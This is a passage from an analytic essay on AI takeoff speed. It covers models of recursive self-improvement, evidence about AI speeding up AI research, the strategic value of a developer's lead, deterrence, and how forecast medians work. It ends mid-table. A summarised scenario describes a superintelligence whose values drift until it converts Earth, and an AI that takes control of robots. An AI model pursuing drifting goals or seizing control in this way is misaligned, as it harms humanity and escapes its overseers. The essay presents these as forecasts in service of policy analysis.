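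Whether progress fizzles or explodes depends on which of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ is larger. For software to improve at a steady rate, $\lambda$ times the growth rate of research effort must equal $\beta$ times the growth rate of the software, so $\lambda/\beta$ equals software growth divided by effort growth. Cunningham and colleagues put both growth rates at roughly a tripling each year, which makes the ratio about 1 and places AI almost exactly on the border between the two cases. A modest error in either estimate would be enough to change the forecast from a fizzle to an explosion or the reverse.

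The pace of progress may also depend on how many developers share their ideas. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, improvements that pass between organisations can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even if no single organisation's research would be. Published research and employees who change jobs might therefore speed up takeoff as well as help followers catch up.

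### What the equation leaves out

The equation assumes that better software brings proportionally more research effort. But researchers, whether people or programs, need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the company had a hundred times as many researchers and no more chips, each would have a hundredth of the computing power to test ideas with. How much that would slow progress depends on how well clever researchers can make up for having fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, had earlier tried to estimate this from data on leading AI companies, but their results were inconclusive.

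Adding AI researchers also doesn't shorten a test that takes a month to run. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the outcome depends on how quickly technologies for running research in parallel improve. If their rate of improvement lies between that of the technological frontier and the growth rate of research inputs, the explosion comes later but still comes. If these technologies improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

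Some parts of AI software are also close to a natural ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Even without a ceiling, progress on one part of a process is worth less and less if the other parts stay the same. Suppose that training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free. The total cost falls by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt," in which progress accelerates until the part that hasn't improved becomes the bottleneck.

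They also cite evidence that software progress has relied on ever larger training runs. In a 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that software improved about 2.5-fold a year for models at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If some new methods only help bigger models, AI researchers could discover many of them and still have to wait for the chips needed to use them. But developers may have found methods that suit large models because they had reason to look for them, and researchers short of chips might look for different ones.

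Some of the omitted factors would speed the loop up. The equation keeps the supply of chips fixed, but better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, which help to train better AI. The computing power used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. More chips could sustain a software loop that would otherwise fizzle out, but progress would be much slower than with software improvements on existing machines, because it would require building factories and power stations. Local opposition can also block construction, and it stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

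### Davidson's model and its successor

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built a model that includes several of these considerations. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Many AI systems could automate these tasks between them, rather than one system automating them all.

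He measures progress in "effective compute," which combines the computing power used in training with the quality of the algorithms. He estimated how much more effective compute the second kind of AI needs than the first, then simulated how quickly developers would get there. In each step of the simulation, AI automates a share of the tasks in software and hardware research. That speeds up the research, though with diminishing returns, and the better software and chips raise effective compute. AI can then automate a larger share of tasks in the next step.

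The result depends heavily on the size of the gap in effective compute between 20% and 100%. Suppose computing power grows four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold. Developers would then cross a gap of a factor of 1,000 in two and a half to three years, ignoring any acceleration from AI. A gap of a factor of a million would take twice as long. Nobody has observed either end of the gap, so the estimate of its size rests largely on judgement.

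Davidson's best guess was that AI would go from being able to readily do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, and become significantly superhuman less than a year later. The three years don't include the time employers would take to hand the tasks over. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where each point on the slope is only slightly lower than the one before but the descent is still terrifyingly fast.

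Davidson set the requirements for human-level AI by comparison with the human brain. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, instead based its successor model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), on METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate, or 80% in some versions. The group had come to think that trends in these horizons were better evidence than a comparison with the brain, and that Davidson had underestimated both the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms.

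The model uses projections of the leading company's computing power and human workforce, and runs in three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder" that could replace all the company's programmers. The second ends with a "superhuman AI researcher," which also matches the company's best researcher in "research taste," the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself without human help until it either reaches superintelligence or stalls for lack of chips. The group defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. The model's main output is how much AI speeds up software research over time.

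Research taste matters so much because experiments are the bottleneck. Once AI can write all the code instantly, further improvements in coding add little, but a researcher with better taste still learns more from the same number of experiments. The speed of takeoff therefore depends mostly on three parameters: how much more a top researcher learns from an experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

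With the estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, better taste alone isn't enough for an explosion in the median case, because each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. But doubling times get shorter in 38% of his simulations, and in 17% they shrink at least as quickly as the group had assumed for *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. More chips and better coding also help, so superintelligence can arrive quickly without an explosion driven by taste. In the simulations, the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence was 26% within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds hardware.

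The group says that only some of the parameter values behind these percentages are supported by data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on arrival dates, and he thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than better parameter estimates.

The speeds before and after the threshold are connected in the model. Among the simulations that reached superhuman coding in 2027, 35% had doublings that shrank faster than in *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all simulations. AI that is already good at speeding up research tends to reach the threshold sooner and progress faster afterwards. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because companies will have built far more data centres by a later date, so whichever method finally works could have a huge stock of chips to run on. A writer who expects a late arrival can therefore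 cite the simulations in support of a slow takeoff or Kokotajlo's argument in support of a fast one.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder more than a year earlier. In August 2026, the group added two ways of estimating that milestone, from AI companies' revenue and from "coding uplift," which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. A simplified version of the uplift calculation shows how much the pace depends on the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates put uplift at 2 today and at 20 for an automated coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The excess needs just over four doublings to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. If the doubling time is three and a half months, as the group infers from surveys of Anthropic's employees, it takes about 15 months.

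Two of the August changes affected takeoff in opposite directions. AI Futures Project had previously let software improvements take effect without waiting for developers to train a new model. It now simulates the training runs, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. But after new tests of research taste, Lifland concluded that AI was improving at it faster than he had thought. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, still worried about unmodelled delays, so he set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulations.

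The group also clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they do not account for slowdowns that governments order or companies agree to. Anyone who uses the forecasts in a scenario with strong regulation has to add the expected delay to them.

### Why the economy may lag behind

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower transformation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. Like Sarma and colleagues, he and Kapoor distinguish a technology's invention from its use in products and its spread through society, or "diffusion." Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates diffusion with the example of persuading law firms to adopt a new AI research tool. Adoption depends on changes in organisations and professions, which better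 models don't necessarily speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor class most generative AI advances so far as inventions.

Company surveys so far support forecasts of modest gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, and on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These effects are small compared with those AI's developers expect, which would surpass the Industrial Revolution's, but the executives had little reason to anticipate abilities that didn't yet exist.

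A fast takeoff is still possible. AI companies use their own research tools, and they can adopt a new model the day they finish training it. The feedback loop could run from start to finish inside one company while law firms, for example, are still negotiating to buy the previous year's product. Christiano's test of takeoff speed would not detect this, because it relies on faster growth in world output.

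Cunningham and colleagues give a second reason why research could speed up without the wider economy doing the same. They separate the "narrow" capabilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that most jobs require. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise such tasks at enormous scale, whereas checking whether a hospital has improved takes years. In their model, growth in narrow capabilities can sustain itself without any acceleration in broad ones. Such a world might have major advances in mathematics and materials but fairly ordinary schools and courts. Progress could still spread to broad capabilities if, for example, a narrow system discovered how to make AI learn a new job from very few examples.

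The main question for the normal-technology view is how much AI could speed up its own adoption. Electricity couldn't redesign a factory to suit electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI might redesign a firm or start a competitor without the old procedures, which would remove some of the delay. It wouldn't shorten a ten-year study of a drug's side effects or make voters accept an AI judge. So the historical record is probably a fair guide for sectors with strict rules and physical constraints, but a worse one for software or finance. A scenario in which every sector changes on the same schedule is hard to defend under either view.

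### Evidence that the loop is running

AI is helping with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation in September 2026 and concluded that it doesn't yet help enough for progress to accelerate without growing numbers of people and chips.

They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their data, making software about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to a model's score. With $\lambda$ and $\beta$ roughly equal, the loop can sustain itself only if each point raises research productivity by more than $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

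To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering at all. By April 2026, engineers at Anthropic were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, or about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

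The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because employees estimated it themselves and coding is only part of research. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points is about 4% per point. But the threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, though one estimate they list is tenfold. Changing that figure alone lowers the threshold to about 7%, which Anthropic's self-reported gain would meet. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the loop is near the threshold than that it is safely below it.

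It also averages over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in a project with those of its own researchers. The models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Both companies have an interest in impressing investors, and using more computing power for AI coding doesn't prove that it helps. Still, the Anthropic result would matter a great deal if outsiders confirmed it, because a fast takeoff in the AI Futures Model requires gains in research judgement.

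Some independent researchers are more sceptical. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents a study by Peter Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and others that reached the conclusion in the title. If the slowest part of research sets the pace, a company could code far faster while its research speeds up much less. Kirgis and his co-authors treat the strength of such bottlenecks as an open question, and think the answer could dramatically change estimates of the pace of AI progress. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that AI is abruptly transforming research and engineering jobs and that self-improvement is real, but that it doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

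Anthropic has a more direct test, which is whether AI has produced a sustained twofold speed-up in progress. This test doesn't rely on employees' sense of how productive they are, but it could detect a self-sustaining loop late. With $\lambda-\beta = 0.2$, the growth rate doubles only after the software has doubled five times, and the loop is accelerating throughout. A company could also pass the test without any such loop, by buying a great many chips. Passing is therefore better evidence that progress has become fast than of the cause, which a scenario writer needs to know to judge whether the speed will last.

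METR's time horizons are the other widely used measure of pace. They have been doubling about every four months since 2024, faster than before. Kokotajlo takes seriously the possibility that this is the start of an explosion, but he thinks it's more likely that the trend steepened because companies began spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, at around the same time. They can't keep increasing that spending at the same rate once it makes up most of their training budget, so growth may fall back toward its older pace.

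The measure also depends a lot on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's set, and a third to half as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. By that estimate, a model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks could handle about 200 hours of easily checked work but only three to five hours of a company's ordinary work. Scenario writers who say AI can do "a month of work" should specify which kind of work they mean.

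The measurements themselves have problems. METR compares AI with people who have done the same tasks, and the people who did the longer tasks tended to be more skilled. Its statistical method can occasionally lower a model's time horizon when the model gets better at some tasks. Extending the trend also requires longer tasks and more paid hours from experts. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have practically given up by 2027, leaving nobody able to tell steady exponential growth from the start of an explosion.

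Companies could fill some of these gaps with their own records. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how quickly software efficiency is growing inside these companies and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. A little of this information has begun to appear. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict text, had improved over time. OpenAI asked other developers to do the same and suggested using the figures to monitor the pace of progress.

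That month, a METR report from inside Anthropic led many forecasters to expect faster progress. On 10 November, AI Futures Project announced that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 after all. In his commentary *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of these revisions but still puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the AI companies had been describing much the same pace for months, so some forecasters were correcting an old mistake rather than responding to a new discovery. He advises planners to reject any plan that needs more time than a 2027 explosion would allow, as well as any plan that fails if the explosion doesn't come that year.

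## How the speed of progress changes the value of a lead

A developer's lead is the number of months a follower needs to match its current systems. The faster the leader is improving, the larger the gap in capability for a lead of a given length. Two firms that look evenly matched at today's pace could therefore be far apart in capability during a fast takeoff, even if the lead in months stays the same.

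### Four months at two speeds

Suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year on a capability index like Epoch AI's. A developer with a four-month lead is then $15 \times 4/12 = 5$ points ahead. If progress is ten times faster, at 150 points a year, a four-month lead is 50 points.

A five-point lead is smaller than the gap between OpenAI and Moonshot in May 2026. A 50-point lead is more than three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which came out more than a year apart. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, 6.5 points correspond to making software 2.7 times as efficient. A follower could therefore make up five points by training with about twice as much computing power, and could plausibly buy the chips to do so. Making up 50 points would take about 2,000 times as much, which nobody can buy, although that figure extrapolates far beyond the data behind the conversion.

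At the faster pace, a follower has to be within 12 days of the leader to stay within five points. Meta was about two months behind in April 2026, and the same lag would put it 25 points behind. Anyone who forecasts both a very fast takeoff and several evenly matched firms therefore has to explain how the firms stay within days of one another.

The gap between the leader and the follower takes time to open, and it can close again. For example, the leader's progress might speed up for six months and then return to its old pace, with the follower taking the same path four months later.

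| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's advantage in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 6 | 50 |
| 8 | 27.5 |
| 10 | 5 |

The lead stays at four months, but it is worth 50 points for only two months. A leader that wants a lasting advantage has to use those two months to gain something the follower can't copy later, such as control of most of the world's chips.

If the follower speeds up on the same day as the leader, the gap stays at five points and the lead shrinks from four months to 12 days. The follower could speed up that soon if the leader sells access to the AI that does its research, or if the follower steals it. A leader that keeps its best model for internal use gives up revenue but makes the 50-point gap more likely.

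### Theft, imitation and caution

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a defence of the assumptions in *AI 2027*, attributes the short leads of recent years to research methods leaking between companies. Governments can also spy on developers. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the Perry World House collection, cites a RAND finding that frontier companies are years away from reliable protection against sophisticated state attackers. Tighter security also has a drawback, because many researchers would quit if their company moved them to a military base and took away their phones.

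Stolen methods are less useful when progress is fast, because the leader moves further ahead while the thief trains a model. If training takes three months, the leader gains about four points at the old pace and 37.5 at the faster one. Stealing the trained model avoids this delay, but the thief still needs enough chips to run it.

Chips also determine how much a follower can speed up once it has the technology. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. This gives the United States a fivefold advantage, but American companies divide their chips among many projects. If China put chips with 10% of the world's computing power into one national project, the leading American company, with perhaps 15% to 20%, would have at most twice as much. Merging American projects would therefore widen the lead over China,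 but it would also concentrate power within the United States.

A leader can also use its lead to work on safety. Two months of extra testing uses up half of a four-month lead at either speed, but that half is 2.5 points at the old pace and 25 at the faster one. The extra two months may also improve safety more at the faster pace, if the leader can trust its AI researchers to do the safety work.

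Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China and that its advantage is growing. This is some reason to think that America can be cautious without losing its lead over China. But a company with an American competitor two months behind can delay by only two months before it loses its own lead, however far behind China is. An agreement could give everyone more time. In "AI 2040," a policy roadmap that Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast, the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other so that neither feels it has to race.

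### *A 2032 Takeoff Story*

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025) sets out the central expectation of Romeo Dean of AI Futures Project for how AI will develop, with two branches that differ in takeoff speed. Before the split, the United States has more capital and computing power, while China builds up its energy supply, factories and robots. By early 2032, each country has robots worth about $400 billion, but a Chinese robot costs $2,000 and an American one $10,000, so China has 200 million and the United States 40 million. China has also learned to make advanced chips with its own machines. The branches split around the end of 2032, when the leading American company automates all its coding.

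In the fast branch, the company uses five times as much computing power for its internal research. Within about a month, its AI chooses research directions as well as the best people do, and by April 2033 it has invented "brain-like" algorithms that are around 1,000 times more data-efficient. Chinese spies can get the code and algorithms behind the company's AI coder, but China can't easily repeat the training run, which took more than six months and used huge amounts of customer data.

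Two other American companies automate coding two months after the leader. The leader then spends two months working out how to make its next AI love humans, and begins training it when it fears that its rivals have the same algorithms. By the end of the summer, the leader has a superintelligence. This AI loves people at first, much as a child loves toys, but its interests drift. About a century later, it converts the solar system, including Earth, into something it values more.

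In the slow branch, the breakthrough is a way for AI to learn on the job. Progress then depends on how many copies of the AI are working and what they experience, which favours the country with more robots and users. By 2034, American companies pay $2,500 for computing power that costs Chinese companies $500. The United States spends two to three times as much on chips as China but gets about half as many. Each country sabotages the other's projects, China blockades Taiwan, and in June 2035 China completes a superintelligence.

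Even the slow branch ends with progress fast enough to make a four-month lead decisive. The United States is four months behind China, which Dean writes "now corresponds to a huge gap." The Chinese AI takes control of nearly a billion robots and doubles both their number and China's computing power every month. It also builds air defences that can stop nuclear missiles, and the United States surrenders. China keeps control of its AI because researchers have had about a decade to develop safety techniques for this kind of system.

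Dean expects a fast takeoff to favour the United States, which starts with more computing power, and to make AI harder to control because people have so little time. A slow takeoff gives China time to catch up on chips and use its advantages in robots, people and industry, and everyone more time to solve the control problem. Dean stresses that he doesn't think China itself is any better at preventing an AI takeover. The two countries' strategies fit this pattern. In a May 2026 report, JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on frontier capability and China as betting on adoption and on building AI into physical systems.

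But the branches also differ in the kind of AI they involve. The fast one introduces a new kind, which makes earlier safety research less useful, while the slow one keeps the kind that researchers already understand. China might also lose control in a slow takeoff that relied on unfamiliar algorithms, and an American company might keep control in a fast takeoff that used familiar ones. The story therefore illustrates a correlation Dean finds plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in outcome comes from speed alone.

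The arrival date also matters. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project expects computing power to favour America if the intelligence explosion comes in 2027 or 2028, and thinks China will be in a strong position if it comes in the 2030s. In Dean's story, America still wins a fast takeoff in 2033, so he gives more weight to speed.

Dean wrote the story on three Sundays and calls it poorly researched in places, with especially weak endings. After talking to experts, he decided that China would probably take longer to develop its chipmaking machines, and he now gives the story's schedule, or a faster one, about a 30% chance. This makes the branch in which China wins less likely as written, because its victory depends on making more chips than America. He finds it plausible that China would rule fairly generously after winning, but he worries about much worse outcomes.

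### Decisive strategic advantage

Both endings involve what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination." Many people who expect a gradual takeoff doubt that anyone could gain such an advantage. They think trade and theft would always keep rivals only slightly behind, and that those rivals could form a coalition against the leader.

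In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) disputed this. He used "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that pace, a four-month lead equals 3 to 33 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later reported that one of his key arguments had an important flaw and offered an improved version.

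Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a route to dominance that doesn't require attacking anyone. If countries grow at the same constant percentage rate, their shares of world output stay the same. But AI that can do both mental and physical work would let a country turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth could then speed up as the economy gets larger. Forethought uses the equation

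$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output, $t$ is time and $k$ is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is $kY$, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one economy has an output of 60 and grows at 6% a year to begin with, while another has an output of 40 and grows at 4%.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
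|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation implies that the larger economy's output would become infinite shortly afterwards, so it must stop being accurate before then. The conclusion holds only if growth accelerates for long enough, and most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output at the start. Forethought thinks AI could raise the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States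 and its allies together already produce more than half.

Cutting off trade would also reduce a country's output, because no country makes everything it needs. Output might temporarily fall to a third of its previous level. But if the economy could later double within weeks, a government might accept that loss to gain permanent superiority.

Forethought considers the spread of technology a stronger objection. Followers can copy the leader's AI and reverse-engineer its other products. American AI companies would have good reason to work with foreign factories. If an American AI taught German workers to build advanced robots, the robots and the factories would be in Germany. The US government would have to block many profitable sales to prevent this. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort. A bloc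 of America and its allies might make that effort against authoritarian countries, as might a small group that had seized power.

A reader who commented on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects secrets to leak much less once AI replaces human researchers, because nobody would be left who could sell them or join a rival. The reader thinks even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a strong embargo. But a company that sells its AI abroad would still reveal a good deal about it, so this argument applies best to a developer that can do without foreign sales.

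Forethought also asks whether one company could outgrow the world. The company would need a monopoly on frontier AI and more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines. Suppose it had $1 trillion of such capital, against about $400 trillion elsewhere, and nine months before it lost its monopoly. It would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that capital would double about once a year just after AGI, so this would take about nine years. It later judged success more plausible than this suggests, because a software explosion might come first and produce AI that builds factories much faster.

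### Deterrence and the time it takes to build things

The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, thinks nuclear weapons would remove much of the leading country's military advantage. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. To overcome this deterrent, an AI-equipped country would need to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence.

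A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles, and thousands of steps would have to succeed in an operation nobody could rehearse. The target could add decoys and keep its command systems off computer networks. A missile shield wouldn't stop an enemy from smuggling bombs into the country. One of Dean's readers raises this objection to the ending in which America surrenders, since a bomb in a shipping container would bypass China's air defences. A desperate country could also threaten to use engineered diseases.

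These arguments are strong reasons to doubt conquest in the near term, because nuclear weapons already exist and only a few need to get through. They are weaker where deterrence depends on adapting to new technology. Fearon expects a threatened state to respond to a better first-strike capability, but building submarines and changing military procedures take time. A country that gained decades' worth of military technology in a few months would leave its rivals little time to respond. Nuclear weapons also wouldn't keep a country from falling behind economically, unless its government were willing to risk nuclear war over another country's growth.

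A rival could act before the leader finishes. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Zvi explains in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most work, the amount of AI a country can run becomes a major source of economic power, so its rivals have plenty of reason to care how much it can run.

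In his Perry World House paper, RAND researcher Karl Mueller lists possible targets for sabotage, including data centres, chip factories, power stations and researchers. An attack that delayed the leader by two months would halve a four-month lead. A government can't easily threaten retaliation if it can't prove who was responsible, and defending every target would be expensive. If most of a takeoff happens inside a few data centres over several months, a rival may notice too late to respond, or strike early because it fears that it will.

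The threat also assumes that the follower wants to stop the leader. Mueller suggests that China might let America reach AGI first and then copy it, in which case an attack would destroy work that China hoped to use. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aren't trying to achieve AGI and want to use AI as a powerful tool (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). That would make a preventive attack less likely for now, though Beijing might change its mind if it saw America pulling far ahead.

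Even without interference, a lead in software isn't yet a lead in factories or weapons. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires production lines and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. Mueller assumes that major economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to integrate AGI. If physical capital doubles every year, a country that starts growing four months before an otherwise equal rival will have about 26% more capital once both are growing, since $2^{4/12} \approx 1.26$. If capital doubles every month, as in Dean's slow branch, the same head start gives the country 16 times as much as its rival. Whether a short software lead can win a war therefore depends heavily on how fast robots can build more robots, and the sources' estimates of that speed differ by more than a factor of ten.

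### Whether a faster race is more stable

Kreps argues for a faster race because it would shorten the dangerous period in which governments don't know what their rivals can do. Her argument depends on governments being able to follow one another's progress through published tests and signs of computing use, and on full AGI being 15 to 30 years away. She also expects AGI to help by simulating how an adversary might interpret a blockade or sanctions, since many crises escalate because of misunderstandings.

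Brundage considers speed a danger in itself. Developers already give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, but two years earlier some held models back for many months. In a military crisis, automated systems could escalate faster than people could intervene. A government that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might also strike first. The Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines and arms agreements, but Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

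Brundage has the stronger argument unless the transparency Kreps describes exists, because faster progress magnifies errors about a rival's position. An intelligence agency that misjudges that position by two months is wrong by 2.5 points at the old pace and 25 at the faster one, so each month of uncertainty becomes more dangerous even if there are fewer such months. At the faster pace, a government that receives test results every three months could rely on figures that are 37.5 points out of date, and it would have to decide, before the next results arrived, whether to attack.

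## What a median arrival date says and leaves out

AI Futures Project expects that an early intelligence explosion would favour the United States and a later one would help China. If that is right, a scenario writer who wants to say who comes out ahead needs a date. Writers usually use a forecaster's median, the date by which that person sees a 50% chance that the AI in question exists. But two forecasters with the same median can disagree about how likely other dates are, including whether next year is a serious possibility.

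### Four numbers from one forecast

A forecaster who is unsure when transformative AI will arrive spreads the probability over many years. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely. The mode is the most likely year, and the mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability. The 80% interval runs from the date by which arrival is 10% likely to the date by which it is 90% likely.

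The median, mode and mean arrival dates for transformative AI differ, whereas on a symmetrical bell curve they are the same. AI can't arrive earlier than today, but delays could last for decades, so much of the probability is in the next few years and the rest is spread over a long right tail.

A lognormal distribution has this shape. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so AI is as likely to take less than half the median time as more than twice it. Suppose a forecaster's median is 4 years from now and the 90th percentile is 25 years. The spread is then

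$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(25/4)}{1.28} \approx 1.43$$

where 1.28 is the distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve to its 90th percentile. The mode is $4e^{-\sigma^2}$ and the mean is $4e^{\sigma^2/2}$.

| Measure | Years from now | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.5 | 8% |
| 10th percentile | 0.6 | 10% |
| Median | 4 | 50% |
| Mean | 11 | 76% |
| 90th percentile | 25 | 90% |

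This forecaster could truthfully give six months, four years or eleven years as the time until AI arrives. Only about 14% of the probability lies between years 3 and 5, so someone who hears "four years" and plans for roughly that has planned for one case in seven. If there is any chance that AI never arrives, the mean arrival time is infinite.

The tail also affects how a forecast changes with time. Suppose a year passes, AI doesn't arrive, and the forecaster learns nothing else. The earliest dates drop out, and the median moves from year 4 to about year 5.4, which is now 4.4 years away instead of four. If AI still hasn't arrived after five years, the median would be at about year 12. A forecaster whose median keeps moving later may therefore still hold the same assumptions.

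AI Futures Project similarly expects to become more confident about the date if AI seems to be coming sooner, and to spread its uncertainty over more years if AI seems to be coming later. The group also projects that computing power and research staff will grow more slowly in later years, so each additional bit of progress will take longer.

Kokotajlo's own distribution is about as lopsided as the example. It covers the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reports a mode of 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. So one of the best-known advocates of short timelines thinks this AI probably won't arrive by the end of its most likely year. Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential term, which gives 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for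 the one after that and 24% for everything later. The tail is longer still for superintelligence. One of Ord's readers put Kokotajlo's 80% interval at 2027 to 2195 and Lifland's at 2028 to 2165.

### How *AI 2027* got its year

Lifland wrote the first draft of what became *AI 2027* in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, and its 2027 date was Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time. By the time they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but they kept the date. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work, and that everyone on the team still considered 2027 the most likely year or close to it, which made the date roughly the group's mode.

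Kokotajlo and Lifland disclosed this in the first footnote of *AI 2027*, which puts the authors' medians somewhat later than the story and describes the story as "something like our mode." Many readers don't open footnotes. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the introduction saying that they didn't know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been their modal year.

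Some readers still thought it disingenuous to choose a year that the authors expected to be too early. Lifland answered that a mode is fine if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writer is open about it. That standard is loose, since in the lognormal example it would allow any date from 11 months to almost 18 years away.

The confusion got worse when the group released a new model at the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, lists errors in reports by the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with the new model's output, a different kind of number. They also treated that output as Kokotajlo's view, although the website's default settings were Lifland's. The *Washington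 Post* compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.

A fair comparison uses medians throughout.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
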